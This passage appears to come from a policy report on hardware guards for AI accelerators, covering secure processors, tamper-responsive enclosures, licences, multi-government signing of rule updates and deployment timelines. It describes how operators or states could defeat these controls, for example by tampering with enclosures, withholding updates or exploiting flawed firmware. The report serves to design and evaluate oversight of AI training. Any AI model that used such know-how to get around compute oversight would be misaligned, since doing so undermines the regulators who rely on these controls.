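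A mistake like Nvidia's with its driver would matter even if a guard's hardware had no flaws, because a signature proves who released the code without proving that it still contains the rule. Petrie warns that chips could keep using a flawed firmware release indefinitely if their owners never installed a later version that blocked it. A guard against disallowed training would therefore need outside testing before each release, and some proof afterwards that every chip had stopped using any flawed version.

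The comparison slightly understates how well a training guard could work, because Nvidia had no inspectors in miners' homes and miners faced little penalty for getting around the limit. A company with 100,000 registered accelerators would have much more to lose.

### What a wrongful halt costs

Large training runs already cope with frequent hardware failures. If a faulty secure processor blocks its accelerator, the operator can handle the accelerator like any other broken chip, as long as spares are available and the rules allow a quick swap.

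A mistaken judgement about the job itself is more expensive, since replacing the chip won't help. Suppose clearing the run takes two hours, and the cluster loses another half-hour of work because the halt came between checkpoints. Each mistake would cost $500,000. Three would take up 7.5 hours, about the lower end of the everyday cost allowance. Three mistakes in 70 million chip-hours is one per 23 million, a far lower error rate than any published detector has shown.

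Correcting mistakes faster would greatly relax this requirement. If the secure processors paused the run cleanly and a second check cleared it within five minutes, 84 mistaken pauses would delay it by at most seven hours in total. The second check would have to use different evidence, such as the declared compute graph if a power alarm caused the pause, or it would probably repeat the error.

As another protection, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three secure processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. If each processor wrongly blocked a job one time in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two would wrongly block the same job about three times in a million. Voting wouldn't help with a mistake in the rule itself, because all three would apply the same rule. Petrie and Aarne also note that adding manufacturers may increase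 the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip.

Some security measures would also halt chips whose operators had done nothing wrong. Petrie proposes that a chip compare several usage meters and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree, which would make the meters harder to falsify. But an honest operator whose chip had a faulty clock would lose the allowance too.

### Faults that stop many chips at once

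The most serious risk is a fault that every chip shares. A software update could make chips misclassify a permitted job as disallowed, or the licence service could go down just as thousands of licences expired. Spare chips would not help, because they would have the same firmware and depend on the same service. A lapsed licence would also stop every other service on those chips.

Petrie's 2025 design handles a loss of contact mainly by making licences last for days, which would give engineers time to restore the connection. In an emergency, the operator could exchange random numbers and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Losing the authorisation keys would be much worse, because chips that needed them would stop permanently once their licences ran out, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

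A longer grace period protects honest operators but also gives a dishonest one more time. With Nvidia's seven days, the example cluster could start from zero and pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold twice. A guard that counts FLOP can avoid most of this problem, because only the licence needs the grace period. The guard can keep enforcing the last agreed ceiling or gate without contacting anyone. A chip that relies on a licence alone can't do this, so its regulator has to choose between slow refusals and frequent interruptions.

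Staggering the expiry dates would prevent one missed renewal from stopping a whole country's chips on the same day. It wouldn't protect a single large run, which stalls if even 1% of its chips lose their licences. Renewing when half the allowance remains would help more, because an outage would then have to last half the licence period before any chips stopped.

Updates to the rules need similar care. The operator could install each one on a small, separate group of chips and run a range of permitted jobs there before using it in a large run. Rollback protection would prevent the operator from replacing a faulty update with the previous version, so the manufacturer would have to sign the old rules again under a new version number. It should have that release ready before the update goes out.

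## Protecting the processor from tampering

A secure processor can stop a run only while it remains connected to the accelerator and its keys remain secret. The operator has the machine on its own premises, with plenty of time and privacy to tamper with it. Some attacks are also getting easier. O'Gara and colleagues note that the laboratory equipment for imaging and altering chips is becoming cheaper, and chipmakers need it to find manufacturing faults. But circuits keep shrinking and chips have more layers, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach.

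The main defence is a secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference and reacts, for example by erasing keys.

### Revealing tampering or stopping it

Tamper evidence is enough for verification if inspectors would notice when many chips had been tampered with. To perform 10^26 FLOP in a year without the guards, an operator would have to tamper with about 7,900 H100s, or 7.9% of the example cluster of 100,000. Inspectors who examined 56 enclosures at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. If they detected tampering only half the time, they would need to examine about 115.

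Inspecting a sample of chips for tampering works only if the operator can't keep the altered ones out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to tamper with few enough chips that it could plausibly report them as lost, so the rules would need a strict limit on missing chips. They also suggest that every accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any that miss one.

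Inspectors could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in nuclear monitoring, although attackers can reportedly defeat some Cold War seals. Data centres already have cameras, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says international inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips. It also says joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre is feasible in under two years.

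Enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the guard, because the 29-day example run could finish before an inspection revealed the tampering. Petrie and Aarne would still develop tamper evidence first, partly because they expect companies to pay for stronger protection anyway to keep model weights from being stolen.

### How an enclosure detects a breach

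Many enclosures have a conductive mesh in their walls, made of a long winding track of metal or similar material. A circuit repeatedly measures the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling or cutting through the wall changes the reading and triggers the response. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. If several sensors can each trigger the response, an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest having the defences check one another, so that an attacker can't study them one at a time.

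Another method is to send radio waves between two antennas inside the case and monitor changes in how they travel. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports that this method detected probing with thin needles on a running server over ten days. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues used a robot to insert a 0.3-millimetre needle into a working desktop computer at 250 positions. A signal spanning 7 gigahertz detected every insertion, with the alarm threshold set to avoid false alarms in the test.

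Such a wide signal could interfere with regulated radio bands, but a signal only 20 megahertz wide missed 77% of the insertions. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues therefore added a panel with 64 adjustable reflectors, which improved detection at some settings and worsened it at others. They report that a well-tuned panel makes the narrow signal more useful and reduces interference from moving fans. Changing the panel unpredictably also makes the signal harder to fake. The method could suit existing servers, but both studies tested it with needles inserted into ordinary computers, which is very different from a skilled attack on a rack of accelerators.

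An enclosure can also protect a secret key while the power is off by using its mesh as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Manufacturing differences give each mesh slightly different electrical properties. At start-up, a circuit measures these properties and calculates a key from them to unlock the encrypted data inside, so the device doesn't store the key while it is off. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements change and the device can't recreate the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so once the device is running, the circuit can switch to monitoring the mesh and erase the key if it detects damage.

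A physical unclonable function (PUF) is less useful for enforcement, since the accelerator may still work without the PUF's key. Designers could encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware or calibration settings. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a working copy, which an attacker might then use to unlock every chip they had opened.

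Active sensors need a battery to keep working when the chip is unplugged, including during shipping, when somebody could divert the chips before they reach a data centre. Designers would have to decide what happens when a battery runs down. If the enclosure responded as it would to an attack, it would destroy honest customers' chips in storage, but if it did nothing, anyone could wait for the battery to fail before tampering with the chip.

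### What the enclosure does next

The flexHEG design responds to tampering by erasing the secrets on both the accelerator and the secure processor, including the key used to sign statements. Petrie and colleagues include permanently disabling the accelerator as an option. The table lists the main responses described by Petrie and Aarne and by O'Gara and colleagues.

| Response | Effect | Can designers add it to existing chips? | Main drawback |
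|---|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and data | The chip can't sign statements or reveal stored secrets | Yes, with a suitable enclosure | The accelerator may still compute |
| Erase a start-up key or calibration settings | The chip can't start or run properly | Only if the chip depends on them | A leaked copy might revive it |
| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Excess voltage destroys circuits | Yes | The enclosure must always hold enough energy |
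| Set off antifuses (tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent) | Thousands of changed connections disable the chip | No | Needs deep changes to the chip's design |
| Ignite a reactive layer on the chip | Intense heat destroys the circuits | Possibly | Still experimental |

Some commercial security modules already respond to tampering by erasing a key they need to start up. Erasing only the signing keys wouldn't be enough to enforce a training rule. Guarded clusters would reject a chip without those keys, but an operator who had opened thousands of enclosures might connect those accelerators to one another.

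Destroying the chip is more final but harder to do safely. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference, reported tests of small explosive charges as a response to tampering. Of eight set-ups, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The tests required permits and licensed staff. It argued that destruction protects secrets better than erasing them, and proposed a certified container that people could handle safely. No such container exists yet, and most data centres presumably wouldn't want explosives in their servers.

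False alarms also make destructive responses expensive. If each chip's enclosure destroyed the chip by mistake once in 1,000 years, the example cluster would lose 100 chips a year, about eight of them during the 29-day run. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would cost $2.5 million a year. One false alarm per enclosure every ten years would cost $250 million a year. The interruptions would matter less than the lost chips, because a cluster this size would already stop about 54 times a day at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.

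To show with 95% confidence that an enclosure raises a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 years on average, testers would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without one, such as 3,000 enclosures running for a year. The ten-day radio test on one server was far too small to show this. A design could reduce the damage from false alarms by erasing the keys first and destroying the chip only if other sensors confirmed an attack, but the delay would give a real attacker more time.

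### From one chip to a whole building

The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a data centre. The table compares the options using NVL72 boards, trays and racks, and the example cluster. The third column is based on Meta's Llama 3 run and assumes that hardware caused 78% of all the run's stops. The last column assumes chips as fast as the H100.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Average time between hardware stops | Enclosures to defeat for 10^26 FLOP in a year |
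|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 6.5 years | 7,900 |
| Board | 2 | 3.3 years | 3,950 |
| Tray | 4 | 1.6 years | 1,975 |
| Rack | 72 | 33 days | 110 |
| Data centre | 100,000 | 34 minutes | 1 |

Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. A sealed tray or rack of standard size could go into existing buildings. But one successful break-in would free more chips, and a larger surface has more places for a flaw. With chips five times as fast as an H100, an attacker would need only about 22 racks.

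Repairs are the other difficulty, because Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open a closed enclosure. Many stoppages caused by hardware need only a restart. If one in ten required a repair, a sealed rack would lose three or four of its 72 accelerators over three years, roughly the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. Covering these losses with spares would add about 5% to the number of accelerators. That would use up all of the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess operators might accept under regulation. Spares would be easier to use in an NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routing.

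The alternative is to open enclosures under supervision. At the same repair rate, inspectors would have to oversee about four repairs a day in the example cluster and reseal each enclosure. They would also need to check that nobody used a repair to hide tampering.

A smaller enclosure leaves more wiring outside it, so more traffic has to be encrypted. Nvidia dropped NVLink encryption from its eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200 to improve performance, so an enclosure would have to surround all eight GPUs and their four switches to protect the NVLink traffic. Vera Rubin racks, which encrypt every bus, could more easily have a separate enclosure for each tray.

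Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording hashes of everything that crosses a data centre's outer network connections. The operator and the inspectors could each check the equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor that both trusted. But Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody physically monitors the site for hidden connections. Their system also only makes it harder to get the results of an undeclared job out unnoticed, and doesn't directly prevent the job from running.

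RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites to protect AI models from the most capable states, and says they can be built now with proven technology. The design guards against outsiders stealing or manipulating a model, but enforcing a training rule would require similar protection against the operator.

### Getting 1,200 watts through the barrier

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, so an enclosure that works for those devices may overheat an accelerator.

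A thin barrier could go between the chip and its cooling plate. The temperature difference across it would be:

temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (thermal conductivity × area)

Suppose the chip's heat passes evenly through 16 square centimetres of a barrier 0.1 millimetres thick. If the barrier were a plastic film with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it would be 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. If it were a ceramic with a conductivity of 170, the difference would be only about 0.4 °C, plus whatever the joints added. The barrier therefore has to conduct heat extremely well and still contain a mesh that detects tampering.

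A larger enclosure could also contain the cooling plate, but the heat would still have to get out. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, and using radio waves to check the foam's shape.

Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. Removing 1,200 watts from a chip with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 1.7 litres a minute, or 124 litres a minute for the accelerators in a 72-chip rack. The pipes could pass through a protected section of the wall. Alternatively, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would cross the boundary. This looks more practical for a tray or rack than for a single chip, but the larger enclosure brings back the repair problem.

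### What is on the market

Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. The US standard FIPS 140 rates the security of such devices, and level 4 is the highest rating. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

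A start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. It says its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips and stops attackers from disabling controls on them. There appears to be no public independent test of any enclosure built for data-centre accelerators. The rating of a much cooler cryptographic device also doesn't automatically apply to an enclosure for a 1,200-watt chip.

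Confidential computing, which is already on many servers, is a poor substitute for an enclosure. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that attackers with physical access can defeat attestation on widely used confidential computing hardware. Vendors design these products to protect data even from someone who controls the server's operating system, but say the products don't fully protect against physical access. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia didn't claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves should protect against. Under a training rule, a validly signed evaluation result from the operator's own building can therefore be trusted only if the hardware that produced it is also physically protected.

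### Whether a state could free enough chips

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They don't know how much it would cost to defeat the enclosure on each additional device, and their case for flexHEG depends heavily on that cost. Ansari considers physical attacks on thousands of chips economically implausible even for a state.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the possibilities are:

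days needed = chips × days per attempt ÷ (workbenches × success rate)

Suppose an attempt takes five days, half of attempts ruin the chip, and the state has 20 equipped workbenches. Freeing 7,900 chips would take almost 11 years and require 15,800 chips. If practice cut the time to one day per attempt and raised the success rate to 90%, a state with 200 workbenches would need only 44 days. These figures are invented, as no one has published real ones for an accelerator enclosure. Independent specialists could measure the time per attempt and the success rate by repeatedly trying to break into a prototype, and their later attempts would be more informative than their first.

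The larger operation is much harder to carry out in secret. Hundreds of people might have to remove thousands of chips from monitored racks, alter them and put them back without anyone talking. Inspectors would need to find only one altered chip. But a state that has openly left the treaty can expel the inspectors, and then only the enclosure's own response to tampering protects the chips.

According to Ansari, a single secure processor in an enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of off-switches spread across the chip, but it is also a single point of failure. If a chip used both, an attacker would have to get through the enclosure and then defeat the switches.

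An enclosure can delay a state even if the state eventually defeats it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest fixing known weaknesses in each new generation of chips, perhaps every two years, and varying the designs so that one method of attack doesn't work on all of them. An attacker who needed two years to develop a method would then be removing the restrictions from older chips. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would by that time use 25 times as much compute.

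## Who can change the rules, and why an owner might trust the chip

An attacker who can get the secure processor to accept new rules doesn't need to break into the enclosure. One validly signed update could raise the compute ceiling tenfold on every chip in a cluster. Whoever holds the signing keys could also use them against the chips' owner, by setting the ceiling to zero or installing firmware that copies out the owner's model weights.

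Fixing the rules permanently in the hardware would remove this danger, but regulators could then never lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a fixed ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would in two years allow a model that takes 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. Engineers also have to fix bugs, add new kernels to the list of recognised operations, and replace evaluations that developers have learned to game.

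### Signatures from several governments

A phone typically accepts any firmware signed with its manufacturer's key. Petrie and Aarne propose that the secure processor instead store the public keys of n parties and require signatures from at least k of them. When an update arrives, the processor:

1. calculates a hash of the new firmware;
2. ignores any signature from a party that isn't on its list, or that it has already counted;
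3. checks each remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key;
4. installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

Suppose six governments hold keys and k is four. Any four of them can tighten the rules, and any four can loosen them. Any three can block a change by refusing to sign. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which would be two here, but the other four could still sign.)

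| Signatures required | Refusals or lost keys that block all changes | Keys a thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 6 |

The threshold can differ between updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. For example, four of six governments might be able to set the ceiling anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, while a ceiling outside that range would need all six. The bottom of the range matters as much as the top, because a ceiling of zero would block every training run.

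The processor can easily check whether changing a single number tightens or loosens a rule, but it has no general way to check this for new code. Updates can also change the list of signers, so if a whole-system update needed only four of the six signatures, four governments could remove the other two. Requiring all six would prevent this, but would also let any one government block the repair of a flaw it was secretly exploiting.

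Aarne and Petrie mainly consider an arrangement that gives a few major powers a veto each. They expect these powers to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or threaten to do so until that country shared its technology. Smaller states could share a single vote. The drawback is that the government least worried about AI would in effect set the limit for everyone, and each additional veto would slow agreement.

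A signature proves that a government approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that the government hasn't secretly approved another. Petrie and Aarne think that would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the government's private key. Without it, four governments could sign a special update for one company's chips and tell nobody else. The processor could make this harder by accepting only updates that appear in a public log.

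### Making chips install an update

Rule updates can be voluntary if the processor only produces evidence for inspectors, because each signed statement shows which version of the rules was in force. But if the processor has to block disallowed runs, an operator could avoid a stricter rule by not installing it.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting a minimum software version in each licence. For example, a licence might let a chip run until 31 March with version 12 or later. A chip with version 11 would stop as soon as it loaded this licence, and a chip without a new licence would stop when its old one ran out. After an update, rollback protection would keep the operator from returning to version 11. The operator can load the licence and the update by hand or send them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

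The length of the licence determines how long an operator can ignore a new rule. In three months, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three more runs at the old ceiling. Dalrymple wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. The cluster could perform only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, but its owner would have almost no chance to examine a new rule before it took effect.

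In Aarne and Petrie's version, the rules themselves expire, perhaps after one month at first and after three months later on. All the chips would lock down if the governments couldn't agree on the next update, so Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the governments extend the current rules.

That fraction is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a government could vote for a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If extensions needed four of the six signatures, any three governments could threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Three signatures looks like the best choice in this example. The chips would lock down only if at least four governments refused, and because any new rule needs at least four signatures, at least one of the three governments extending the old rule must also have signed the new one. Aarne and Petrie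 suggest keeping each government's key in a guarded device that won't sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset would limit what the key holders could do to an owner. If the licence or the current rules expired, the chip would fall back to a smaller set of permitted work instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and specific approved work on larger clusters, such as running a model that authorities have already judged safe.

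The guarantee is useful only if later updates can't remove it, so nobody could force owners to install a repair either. For example, if the baseline code misjudged the size of a cluster, an operator might be able to link thousands of chips and train without a limit. The regulator could then only ask owners to install a fix, and those who most wanted to exploit the flaw would refuse. Permanently approving a model is similarly risky, because people may discover what it can do only after its release.

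Even a baseline without bugs would become more permissive over time. Suppose it allows 72 linked H100s, which can perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, then three years from now a year's work on those chips would achieve about as much as 2 × 10^25 FLOP does today. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the baseline is hard to set. A generous one weakens the rules, and a very restrictive one gives owners almost no protection.

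A related idea is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates have roughly this effect, because owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. New chips might start with a ban on all large workloads and gain exceptions as evidence of safety accumulated. But the rules couldn't be tightened if a new danger were discovered, and a ratchet has the same problem with repairs as the baseline.

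### How an owner could check for hidden functions

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the original concept, Dalrymple (2025) distinguished three protections an owner should have: confidentiality (nobody can read the owner's data), integrity (nobody can alter it) and availability (nobody can erase it or stop the owner from computing). Under this proposal, the governing authority could restrict only availability, and only under openly disclosed policies. The device must never help anyone violate the confidentiality or integrity of the owner's data, whatever updates it later receives.

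Petrie and colleagues think that last condition is probably infeasible for early versions. It would require a permanent bottom layer of firmware that could check any future rule for a backdoor or a demand to report to an authority. Engineers would have to define those terms precisely and get the firmware right the first time.

A data diode is a cruder, physical protection that lets data enter a cluster but not leave it, so even a malicious update can't send the owner's secrets out over that connection. Dalrymple wants the guard's core functions to work in this configuration. A diode wouldn't suit a cluster that has to send answers to users, though, and a developer would eventually need some way to take the trained model out.

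Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to check the processor itself. The first step is to publish its design and the code that applies the rules, so that outsiders can search them for hidden functions. This can't rule out a weakness subtle enough to look like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such a weakness would be much harder to hide if rivals designed the system together and had to justify every choice.

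Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could pick chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with the published layout. As with spot checks on an accelerator's results, 300 scans would probably reveal a change to 1% of the chips. If someone had altered only ten chips in 100,000, the chance of finding one would be about 3%. A regulator could tolerate that, because ten unguarded chips are too few for a frontier training run. An owner might not, because a single chip that leaks data could be enough to steal a model. Detailed scans may also destroy the chip, in which case no chip in service would have been scanned.

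Some or all of the checks could also run on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). Auditors can inspect the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The owner can also load one of many equivalent layouts, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which circuits would later run the critical parts of the checks. Petrie and Aarne say this makes many hardware backdoors impractical, but not all. For example, a change to the circuits that load the configuration might work with any layout.

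The majority vote among three manufacturers' processors could reduce wrongful halts and would also help protect against hidden functions. One dishonest processor couldn't approve or block a job alone, but two colluding manufacturers could. Voting protects the data less than the decision, because a dishonest processor with its own way to send signals out could still leak what it reads.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each supplies a processor and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could secretly approve a disallowed run, but either could stop the chip by making its processor give a different output. The blocs would have to either trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors might raise the cost of the security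 measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

Mathematical proof could rule out many software bugs. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a 2013–2017 project of the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, but is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which could include a shutdown command that the owner would never accept.

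An owner who uses all of these checks still has to worry about the next update, because a chip that works exactly as described will install a harmful rule if enough parties sign it. So owners need time to read an update before it becomes compulsory, and some power to object.

### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper chip

In August 2025, Nvidia rejected the idea of remote control over its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* notes that Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and argues that hackers could exploit a built-in control. It also argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Nvidia accepted optional software under the user's control, but compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking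 brake.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to the flexHEG design. Nvidia was mainly attacking controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, while flexHEG's rules and code would be public. Aarne and Petrie would also put enforcement only on specialised AI chips. But disclosure doesn't give the owner control, and a chip that stops without a licence is close to the parking brake in Nvidia's analogy. If four signatures are required, one stolen key is no longer enough, but all the chips would still run the same firmware, and an attacker who found a flaw in it might not need any keys.

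Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. It was meant to provide strong encryption while giving the government access through key escrow, where someone else keeps a copy of the key. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system, and that the government's access undermined users' confidence in it.

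The comparison with Clipper is weak for a compute ceiling. Clipper was designed to let the government read private messages, whereas a ceiling only requires the chip to count operations and refuse some of them, so nobody outside needs a key to the owner's data. An evaluation gate is more like Clipper, because the secure processors would encrypt the developer's checkpoint so that only the evaluation machines could open it. A government that controlled those machines would have something close to an escrowed key to the model's weights. Openness alone may not be enough to win owners' trust, since users knew about the government's access to Clipper and still objected.

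Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking. In December 2025, it announced fleet-monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Wccftech quotes the company as saying its GPUs had no feature that would let Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence, to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

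Nvidia therefore now accepts compulsory reporting for some customers, which it had previously treated as optional. But reporting a chip's location doesn't stop it from running, and the November announcement doesn't include an off-switch. Congress may soon raise the question of whether chips should have one. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

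### China's objection to American control

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in mid-2025 over possible tracking functions in the H20, a chip the United States had recently approved for export to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that American legislators were then proposing compulsory location checks and the White House was considering chip tracking. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator also asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denied.

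China's concern is reasonable even without proof that the H20 contains a backdoor. An American company designs the chip and signs its firmware, and that company must obey American law. Even if today's firmware is harmless, a Chinese buyer has little protection against a future update. Other countries have the same problem. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept the risks of the United States being able to track chips and shut them down remotely.

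Giving China one of six keys would only partly help it trust the chips. Under a four-of-six rule, it would need two other governments to help it block a change, so it would probably demand a veto. It would also want to examine the design and monitor the factories, because a vote on updates is worthless if the chip contains a hidden way around it. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe rules agreed by democratic nations, which might make agreement easier but would give China no reason to trust the chips.

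### The danger of concentrated power

A secure processor that works well would make it very easy to control what other people compute. To close a data centre today, a government usually has to send people there or persuade the operator to cooperate. If the chips enforced licences, it could instead decline to renew the data centre's licence. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They call for limits on who can obtain information from the chips and how they can use it.

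Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling computation could be seriously abused. They argue that major governments would adopt it only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that governments that believed this would impose some form of control anyway. Public rules that need several countries' approval would then be better than secret rules made by one. This is a good argument for sharing the keys if controls are coming, but a less convincing one for building the controls early, because a government could take over an existing system in response to a much smaller threat.

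Licences for individual operators need different safeguards than general rules do, because an authority could punish one company by withholding its licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. If there were six such states, all of them would have to refuse before an operator lost the use of its chips. This protects dissidents and unpopular companies well, but one friendly government could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

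An owner could also voluntarily accept a rule that even the owner couldn't remove for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues call this a binding commitment. Two rivals could each commit some of their chips to a ceiling, check that the other had done the same, and then commit more. Neither would have to give an outside body the power to write new rules, although either could let its commitment expire.

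Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. Their simple model assigns a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. A state has no reason to break the agreement if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking it first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first state to break it has less than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. With verification alone, rivals can respond as soon as they detect a violation, which keeps the violator's chance of winning closer to 50%. With enforced rules, a state that secretly found a way around the guard could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.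 It could also refuse to sign an update that would lift those restrictions.

These values are assumptions, and the comparison could go the other way if a state could gain a decisive lead within hours of breaking the agreement. Verification also leaves each side with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the race could start suddenly if the agreement collapsed. Even so, Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to protect owners is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and without forced updates. An owner would have much less to fear from such a chip, but it wouldn't block a disallowed training run unless the owner had committed it to a ceiling or an evaluation gate.

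## Cost, timetable, coverage and the alternatives outside the chip

Even if governments settled the rules and the keys now, manufacturers would need years to add a secure processor to their accelerators, and developers would go on using the chips they already own. Some researchers therefore favor starting with checks from outside the chip, which could begin much sooner but mostly can't stop a training run.

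### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a secure processor to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, but some of their sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout. Petrie and Aarne also use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier training 2.7–3.9 years after the next one launches, because newer chips soon supply most of the world's computing power. Adding the two periods gives 3.7–7.9 years until accelerators without the processor stop being useful for frontier training.

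Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Retrofitting a guard to existing servers, for example in a replacement network card, would avoid the wait for new chips. Proponents think retrofitting would take 2 to 4 years.

| Route | Development | Replacing older chips | Total | If work began in December 2026 |
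|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators (flexHEG estimate) | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | August 2030 to late 2034 |
| New accelerators (CNAS estimate) | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Retrofitted guard | 2–4 years | not needed | 2–4 years | late 2028 to late 2030 |

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. Every date in the table is later than that. The estimates for new accelerators assume that the world's computing power keeps growing fast. If a shortage of electricity slowed this growth, older chips would remain useful for longer.

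AI would change a great deal in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10^24 by August 2030. By late 2034 it would take about 3 × 10^22, less than a tenth of GPT-3's total, although a trend measured up to 2024 may not last that long. Some people don't expect to have even four years. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found that some deadlines in a US bill against chip smuggling, the longest about four years, fell beyond Rehman's own AI timelines.

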